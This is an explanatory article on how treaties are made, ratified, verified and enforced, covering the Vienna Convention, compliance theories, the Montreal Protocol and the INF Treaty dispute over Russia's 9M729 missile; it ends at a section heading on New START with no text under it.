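# How international treaties are made and enforced: arms control, export controls and agreements on AI

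## How a treaty is made and what makes it binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether they call it a convention, protocol, pact, covenant or something else. States have used treaties to cap nuclear arsenals, ban chemical and biological weapons and promise one another military help. They also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding, which lawyers call political, voluntary or non-binding commitments. Supplier states use such commitments to coordinate their export controls, and most of what governments have so far promised one another about artificial intelligence is also non-binding.

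The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, contains most of the rules on treaties. It entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the State Department treats many of its provisions as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation".

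### From mandate to signature

Work on a treaty starts with a mandate, which sets out what negotiators may discuss and should produce. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, the mandate came in January 1994 from the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva. Mandates can be as contentious as treaties. Governments have wanted a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons since the 1990s, and a dispute over whether it should also cover existing stocks has helped keep serious talks from starting.

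Negotiators then bargain over definitions, limits and inspections, and over the final clauses on entry into force, amendment and withdrawal. Adoption fixes the wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, it requires the consent of all the states that drafted the text or, at an international conference, two thirds of those present and voting, unless the states choose another rule. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision, and in August 1996 India objected to the test-ban text. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a summary by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. India's objection had delayed the treaty by two or three weeks. Adoption does not by itself bind any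 state, so India was not obliged to join.

Signature comes next. Some treaties bind states as soon as they sign, but arms control treaties usually must also be ratified, so signing one mainly signals that a government intends to proceed. The signature's one legal effect before ratification comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A nuclear test would clearly defeat a test ban. It is much less clear that building a few more missiles before ratification would defeat a treaty limiting their number, since the state could still remove them afterwards. A signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in May 2002 when it told the UN Secretary-General that it would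 not become a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

### Ratification and reservations

Ratification is the act by which a state, after signing a treaty, confirms that the treaty binds it. In international law, the word means the formal instrument that the government deposits with another government or an international organisation, though people often use it for a vote in parliament. Between signature and ratification, the government has time to win any approval its constitution requires and to pass the laws it will need to comply.

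When it signs or ratifies a treaty, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state alone. Article 19 permits this unless the treaty forbids the reservation, the treaty allows only certain other reservations, or the reservation would undercut the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation's effect between any two states depends on how the other state responds. Suppose state A attaches a reservation to a clause on inspections. If state B accepts it, or says nothing for twelve months, the clause applies between A and B only as A has modified it, and B's obligations to A change in the same way. If state C objects, the treaty still applies between A and C without the disputed part of the clause, unless C firmly declares that the treaty will not apply between them. A can withdraw its reservation at any time, in writing.

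A treaty with many reservations becomes a set of slightly different bilateral agreements. States can accept this in many fields, but in arms control it would defeat the purpose, because a state gives up a weapon on the understanding that others have given up the same one. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspectors, both prohibit reservations to their articles.

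### Two entry-into-force clauses

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. The Vienna Convention lets the drafters set the conditions for entry into force, and their choice can determine whether the treaty ever takes effect. If they set none, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary deposited the 65th instrument of ratification on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles, had not yet ratified when Hungary did. Opponents in the US Senate could no longer stop the convention after that, but they could still keep the United States out of it and out of the body that would supervise inspections.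 The United States ratified four days before the convention entered into force, and Russia followed in November.

By contrast, Article XIV of the test-ban treaty delays entry into force until 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has ratified, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains. Annex 2 lists the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives totals of 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, nearly three times the number of ratifications that sufficed for chemical weapons. Those ratifications include only 35 of the 44 listed states. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification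 in 2023. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption, so no party can yet demand an on-site inspection under it.

The drafters made the list because a test ban without the states that can build and test a bomb would have restrained mainly countries with nothing to test, and because some nuclear powers would not accept limits that left India, Pakistan and Israel free. But a list of indispensable states gives each of them a veto, and a state gives up nothing by holding it. The chemical weapons clause ran the opposite risk, that the treaty would take effect without the main possessors of those weapons, but the approaching date of entry into force helped to bring them in. One success and one failure do not prove a rule, but they show that demanding universal membership at the start can leave a treaty binding on nobody.

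After a treaty enters into force, the parties register it with the United Nations. If they do not, Article 102 of the UN Charter bars them from invoking it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The founders of the League of Nations introduced registration after the First World War to prevent secret alliances.

### Performance, amendment and exit

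Article 26 of the Vienna Convention contains the central rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". A treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The Convention creates no police force to enforce treaties, and in most disputes a state has to consent before a court can hear the case, so states comply largely for reasons outside the Convention.

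Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so after a few amendments different parties may have different obligations. Drafters in technical fields therefore include a faster amendment procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, administrative and technical changes to the annexes pass if the executive council recommends them and no party objects within 90 days.

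A party may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree (Article 54). If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the parties by default may not withdraw, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case a party must give twelve months' notice (Article 56). Arms control treaties rarely lack such a clause. The test ban's clause, which Peace and Health Blog quotes, requires a state to give six months' notice and explain that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized its supreme interests". The state decides for itself whether such events have occurred, so in practice the clause only makes it wait and explain its decision publicly.

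Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty without legal ground or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one of two parties commits such a breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. With many parties the rules are more careful:

- all the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator or altogether;
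- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator;
- any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position.

Disarmament treaties are the standard example for the last rule, since one state's secret arsenal threatens all the others. Articles 61 and 62 also allow a state to leave in two narrow cases, when performance has become impossible or when circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

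Article 60 lets the injured party stop doing what it promised, after notifying the others and normally waiting three months for objections. That is a reasonable remedy in a trade agreement. But permission to start rebuilding is little help to a state that has destroyed its weapons and discovers that its rival has not, which is why arms control negotiators spend so much of their effort on detecting breaches early.

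### Approval at home: the United States

A country's constitution determines who can commit it to an international agreement. The United States is the most instructive case because it makes international agreements in several forms with very different approval requirements, and because its Senate has blocked treaties that its presidents wanted.

In US usage, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law, covering only agreements that the president submits to the Senate and that two thirds of the senators present approve. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, but it is the president who then ratifies the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senators often agree unanimously to skip consideration of the treaty text and go straight to the resolution. They may attach conditions, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties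 in U.S. Senate Records* notes. The two-thirds rule allows 34 of 100 senators to block a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Two years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed to win even a majority, with 48 in favour and 51 against.

US presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) cites scholars who estimate that such treaties make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era. The rest are executive agreements, which are equally binding on the United States under international law. Congress authorises most of them by ordinary statute, often in advance. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's constitutional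 powers alone. The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing the form of an agreement, but these are broad enough to leave it considerable discretion.

In the executive branch's view, non-binding instruments need neither the Senate's consent nor a statute. Congress has responded by requiring the State Department to report on them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the department to report executive agreements, and a 2022 amendment extended this duty to significant non-binding instruments and required the department to name the legal authority for each. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the published statements of legal authority up to July 2026 and found that, for non-binding instruments, the department always relied on the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy. These instruments included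 the June 2026 Islamabad memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on military uses of AI.

The reporting is incomplete. The act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 Congress's auditors made seven recommendations, including that the State Department report more promptly and completely. In August a federal court allowed most of a lawsuit over late and missing publication to go ahead. Congress can demand more, as it did when it required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, whether or not it was binding.

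### Why states choose a political commitment

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) finds that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in US practice, and include many of the most consequential deals of recent years. Ministers can announce a political commitment on the day they agree it, without waiting for ratification or having to win over a hostile third of a senate. They can revise it at the next meeting. They need not register it with the United Nations, and many governments have no rule requiring them to publish it, which suits intelligence and defence ministries in particular. In a 2025 submission quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States praised the "flexibility" of commitments with "minimal procedural or other requirements". The parties can also start with a political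 commitment and make a treaty later, once they have seen whether the arrangement works.

Hathaway's presentation *Nonbinding International Agreements* gives three reasons why negotiators might prefer a binding agreement to a nonbinding one. Breaking a legal obligation can damage a state's reputation and lead its partners to take reciprocal measures, even where no court is likely to hear the case. A legal obligation can also bring in domestic courts. And ratification takes effort, so a government that ratifies signals that it intends to keep its promises. Durability is a further reason, since the next government can drop a political commitment without a notice period.

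How much a state loses by forgoing a treaty depends on the terms that treaty would have had. Many arms control treaties can end on a few months' notice and give no court jurisdiction over breaches, so the loss of legal protection may be modest. The larger loss is often domestic, because a treaty that has passed a legislature has supporters there, and implementing laws that officials must apply until those laws are repealed.

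### Telling one from the other

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a binding treaty. In 2017 the ICJ treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a binding treaty. In 2025 it held that the "Bata Convention", which Gabon had invoked against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law. Rwanda and the United Kingdom have since argued over the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements in an arbitration about their asylum partnership.

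The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the General Assembly set up in 1947 to develop and codify international law, has had the question on its programme since 2023. Its rapporteur, the French lawyer Mathias Forteau, proposed six draft conclusions in the *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), but the UN's funding crisis shortened that year's session and delayed the debate. On 5 June 2026 the International Law Commission (2026) provisionally adopted five conclusions that address the same issues.

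*The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) compares the proposed and adopted wordings of the International Law Commission's definition of a non-binding agreement. The Commission defines it as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. Whether a text meets this definition depends, case by case, on what its participants intended. They may state their intention expressly, but if they do not, a reader has to infer it from several elements taken together.

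The members argued most over texts that declare themselves non-binding. Forteau first proposed that such a declaration, if made by all parties, should be "sufficient" to settle the matter, but the adopted version says "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, speaking as chair of the drafting committee, explained that "normally" is there because other provisions may contradict the disclaimer, such as a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal. Some members wanted a legal presumption that the disclaimer holds, and others refused, fearing that it would let governments write obligations and then disown them. Santalova also mentions two mixed texts, both codes of conduct against piracy, that declare themselves non-binding except for a single provision.

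These conclusions are not binding, and the Commission chose the phrase "elements of clarification" to reassure governments that it was not writing rules for them. The conclusions also lack their most useful part, the list of indicators of intent. Forteau is to propose it in 2027, together with conclusions on the legal effects that a non-binding agreement can still have, for example as evidence of how its participants interpret an existing treaty. The International Law Commission (2026) issued its report on 14 September, and the General Assembly's legal committee began to debate it on 26 October, according to the meeting list in the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

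### Legal force and checking

Even when a text is clearly a treaty, its parties need a way to find out whether the others comply and a way to respond if they do not. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on compliance. States can do part of this remotely with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems. They need on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility, to check what satellites cannot detect. Enforcement is what other parties or institutions do to deter, punish or reverse a breach.

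Legal form settles neither. Drafters can write a binding treaty with no inspectors, and governments can invite inspectors under a deal that none of them regards as law. That gives four combinations:

| | Checked, with a planned response to a breach | Little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Political commitment | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023) |

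The columns are a rougher division than the rows, because verification can be strong while enforcement is weak, and a voluntary pledge may have no inspectors but a published table of who has met it. The test-ban treaty is hard to place even among these four, because it binds nobody yet, but the preparatory commission for its future organisation already runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions.

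## Why states keep or break their agreements

A government that breaks a treaty seldom faces a court that can stop it, but it does have to deal with the reactions of other governments and of people at home who have come to rely on the agreement.

Reciprocity is the simplest pressure on states to comply. If one side stops complying, the other can stop too, and a material breach gives it legal grounds to do so. The threat works best between two parties who both lose when the agreement fails, as with a tariff deal or a missile limit. It works badly when retaliation would harm others. No government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, and a state that resumes polluting in retaliation hurts every compliant party along with the violator. A government with a reputation for breaking its word may also struggle to find partners for other agreements, or have to accept harsher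 terms. This penalty is vaguer, since each partner has to decide which past conduct is relevant.

Inside a government, compliance is usually the default. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that officials have no time to reassess whether every commitment is still worthwhile, so they follow the rule, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Lobbies can push for or against compliance. Exporters defend a trade agreement that opens foreign markets, while industries that compete with imports want exceptions. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that leaders therefore prefer moderate penalties, high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them give in to a powerful industry during a recession.

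A treaty can also provide a benefit that violators lose. International limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea achieved little from 1954 to 1978, when discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away ships without a certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

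Sanctions are the most visible penalty, but states use them sparingly because they are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, authorised retaliation only once, partly because the accused state could block it. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), reversed the rule in 1995, so that retaliation would go ahead unless every member objected. But the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019, and a losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

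### The threat of lost cooperation

Game theorists model reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two rivals agree not to build a weapon. In a year when both comply, each gets 3 points. When both build it, each gets 1. If only one builds it, that rival gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game lasts one year, the agreement collapses, because building earns 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds.

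Now let the game go on indefinitely, and let each state value a point next year at 0.9 of a point today. Each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then builds the weapon for good. A state that always complies gets 3 + (3 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.9²) and so on, which adds up to 30. If it cheats and its rival finds out after one year, it gets 5 once and 1 a year from then on, for a total of 14. The total grows with every year that the cheating stays secret, and it grows faster if the weapon is more valuable:

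| Years before the rival finds out | Total if cheating earns 5 a year | Total if cheating earns 9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 31.7 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 51.7 |

Since complying is worth 30, a state gains from building the weapon worth 5 a year only if it can hide the programme for at least seven years. For the weapon worth 9, three years are enough. In general, the threat deters cheating when δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), where δ is the value today of a point next year, L is the number of years before detection, and T, R and P are the yearly payoffs from cheating alone, from mutual compliance and from mutual arming. Impatience weakens the threat, as slow detection does. A government that values next year's point at only 0.7, perhaps because it expects a war, gains from building even the less valuable weapon if it can hide the programme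 for two years.

The example assumes that retaliation still hurts the violator when it comes, which might not be true if the violator had gained a weapon that wins a war outright. Breakout is when a party rushes, openly or secretly, to gain a prohibited capability before others can respond. The response window is the time others have to detect the breakout and act before the capability becomes decisive. If the window is two years, detection in the third year is too late, however severe the planned punishment. The example also leaves out false alarms. Permanent retaliation over a misread satellite photograph would destroy a good agreement, which is one reason governments often overlook small breaches.

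Deeper commitments need stronger threats because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits. Downs and colleagues show this with a model in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs will sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's payoffs.

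### Manage breaches or punish them?

Chayes and Chayes think that threats of this kind explain little of how states behave under real treaties. They assume that states generally intend to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove it. A researcher counting compliance would have to decide how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as the more useful one for people who draft and run treaties. A state cannot be bound without its consent, and governments bargain for months, internally and with each other, to fit the text to their interests, so most parties have little reason to break it.

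On this view, most breaches have more ordinary causes, such as ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or administrative capacity, or economic and social changes that it cannot control. The remedies are to settle disputes about meaning, provide technical and financial help, and make every party's conduct more transparent. A treaty also needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance, which the parties can adjust over time.

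Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts after rehearsals are cut, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that the orchestra switched to easier pieces. States also choose which agreements to sign, which creates a selection problem. If they sign only those they can easily keep, their compliance record will be excellent but will provide almost no evidence about whether they would keep harder commitments.

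A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying took little sacrifice. The naval treaty signed by the main powers in Washington in 1922 required much more, and several parties cheated. Japan did so systematically and often in secret, and one Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Navies able to build such ships could surely have measured them, so inability to comply is a poor explanation for the cheating.

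High compliance rates cannot settle the dispute, because both theories predict them. A better test would compare equally deep treaties with and without enforcement, or follow one field as its rules tighten. Downs and colleagues take the second approach with world trade and European integration, where enforcement grew stronger as the obligations deepened. That fits their theory, though states that already trust one another may be more willing both to make deep commitments and to let a third party judge their disputes. Depth is also hard to measure. The large arms cuts around 1990 look deep compared with Cold War trends, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

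Individual breaches may reveal more about why states break agreements than average compliance rates do. If incapacity causes breaches, they should cluster in poor or disorganised states, governments should have little reason to hide them, and aid should end them. If temptation causes them, states that could have complied should commit them, in secret and where the gains are largest. The tanker rules give some support to both sides, because the switch to ballast tanks brought heavier penalties and made violations much easier to see.

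### Why arms control is rare

Rival states seldom inspect each other constantly, even if fast detection would deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the transparency needed to prove compliance can make a state easier to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out, what else it holds and perhaps whom they could recruit there.

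Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The monitoring state needs a good enough chance of detecting a violation to make cheating unattractive. It must also learn so little else of military value that it would still rather keep the deal than attack or build up its own forces. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat secretly when

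[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ (λ × G) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value created by the deal, which the cheat stands to lose, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, then τ must be at least 0.375. The two states need no inspections if satellites and spies can provide that chance of detection. Otherwise, they need inspectors who can reach it without exposing too much. If inspectors cannot do that, no agreement on access will satisfy both sides.

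In theory, if inspections revealed whether a state was complying but nothing else of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. US investigators later concluded that Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which they could monitor without inspectors, but failed to agree on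 limits for armies and air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Downs and colleagues cite a study that found the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, which makes the treaty a weaker example than it seems. Outsiders could count battleships more easily than they could check the tonnage of cruisers or find fortifications on Pacific islands, so the limits on battleships may have made the whole treaty look better monitored than it was.

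The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries. The theory might explain that share, though other obstacles were also present. The trade-off should be mildest for large, distinctive objects at sites with few other secrets, and harshest for small or easily hidden ones inside military facilities. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, adds a further difficulty because states want to restrain the military competition without giving up valuable civilian applications, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) discuss in *Dual Use Deception*. The willingness to take risks can also change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to agreements, including closely inspected ones between states that had expected each other to cheat.

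### Do treaties achieve what they are for?

A treaty can fail even when its members comply with it. Chayes and Chayes cite the whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) studied treaties' outcomes in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of separate studies. Those 82 evaluations covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus.

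Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Pooled results for the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security) showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty studied, including more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

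Outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement for separate analysis in advance. This finding counts somewhat against Chayes and Chayes, who expected transparency to deter violations even without sanctions. It fits the repeated game, in which detection matters because it leads to a response.

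The finding is still an association. Drafters do not add enforcement clauses at random, and governments that accept one may already be more willing to comply. Research on trade agreements raises the same doubt. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) reran 94 statistical models from sixteen studies and found that membership of GATT or the WTO had a significant "effect" on 34 percent of outcomes with little or no theoretical link to trade rules. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold, so members evidently differ from non-members in ways that the models don't account for. Such differences could also explain the fall in child labour that Poirier and Hoffman credit to GATT, one of the largest benefits in their review.

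Treaties may affect how states behave even when selection explains part of their compliance. In an earlier dispute over an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, Jana von Stein argued that the states that accepted the rule were already inclined to follow it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing change how governments behave, but governments may equally have signed when they were already about to change course.

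The review is of limited use for arms control. It excluded bilateral treaties, including those that set the main US-Russian nuclear limits. It also converted different outcomes into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. This puts outcomes such as tariffs and child health on one scale, but a small effect in a large sample can then score higher than a large effect in a small sample. When there are few studies of security treaties, a pooled result near zero is weak evidence that the treaties failed.

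### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines help with punishment. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. Parties had to ban CFC imports from states outside the treaty, and later exports to them, unless those states could show that they met the same limits. Parties also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to states that stayed out. The import bans cost the parties little and protected their own firms, so the threat was more believable than most sanctions.

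Trade restrictions alone would have been unfair to poorer states, because rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Those countries also received more time to switch. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund gives governments the means to comply, and a government that doesn't comply could lose the funding.

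Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol was deep, citing economists who thought it mostly wrote down cuts that producers were already prepared to make. Most of the early reductions did come before ratification, and the criticism is fair for the 1987 text, which required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. But later amendments required a complete phase-out, and the parties added a fund to help developing countries comply as the obligations grew. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline, other parties restricted its exports and helped pay to close its plants, combining the penalties favored by the enforcement school with the assistance favored by the managerial school.

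Atmospheric measurements revealed a more serious breach. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010, and its concentration in the atmosphere had been falling steadily. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, which implied undeclared new production. Global measurements could not identify the source, but in 2019 researchers combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Foam manufacturers there had been using the banned gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

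The parties did not need to impose trade sanctions, which supports the view that exposure and a government's wish to stay in good standing can be enough to secure compliance. But stopping some foam makers cost China little, and detection still took about six years. Monitoring was also unusually easy to accept because the gas drifted across the border, so measuring it did not require letting inspectors into factories.

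## US-Russian nuclear limits: the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their arms agreements of the 1970s by national technical means alone, without admitting inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, changed that.

### A ban on a whole class of missiles

The INF Treaty obliged both countries to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to build or flight-test such missiles again. By the deadline in mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Crews could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, so the treaty eliminated delivery systems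 without reducing the stock of nuclear explosives.

Inspectors also visited declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, to confirm the starting inventory and later the absence of missiles. Up to thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in central Russia. The factory still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the banned SS-20's, so the inspectors measured large vehicles leaving the gate and could X-ray missile canisters. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

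The Reagan administration originally demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Once the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, US officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors at American intelligence and weapons sites, and the administration settled for access to listed facilities. This is an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A total ban is easier to verify than a ceiling. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who sees 60 at one base can't tell whether the limit has been broken without knowing how many are elsewhere, whereas under a ban a single missile proves a violation. A ban also ends the routine training, maintenance and test flights that could hide illegal activity. These advantages depend on observers being able to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. The INF Treaty still allowed ground-launched missiles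 with ranges under 500 kilometres, and missiles of any range on ships and aircraft, and the dispute that ended it was about whether particular weapons fell under these exceptions.

### The dispute over the 9M729

In July 2014 the US government announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile in the banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, and by 2017 it said Russia had deployed it. In November 2018 US intelligence said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

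Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists. US officials stayed away because a display could not show how far the missile flew.

Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty too. It complained about American armed drones and the target rockets used in missile-defence tests, but its most serious complaint was that US missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that these launchers lacked the necessary software and had never fired a cruise missile from land. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family. The test showed that the hardware could be adapted, but did not prove that the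 United States had violated the treaty while it was in force.

Inspectors could not settle whether Russia had violated the INF Treaty, because inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and had covered only declared sites. The United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and publishing the evidence would have revealed how it was collected. NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in material breach until December 2018, more than four years after the United States first publicly accused it.

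The United States detected the missile, although it believed that testing had begun in the late 2000s, several years before it accused Russia publicly. But it had no way to make Russia give the missile up. It tried meetings of the treaty's commission, trade restrictions on two Russian companies and research on a missile of its own. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

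In terms of the repeated game, losing the treaty was a weak threat because both governments valued continued cooperation less than they had in 1987 and were more tempted to build the banned missiles. Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s that China and other neighbours could build missiles that the treaty prohibited Russia from building, and US officials later made the same complaint about China. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it renounced a moratorium it had declared on deploying such missiles.

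### Three ceilings and how to count toward them

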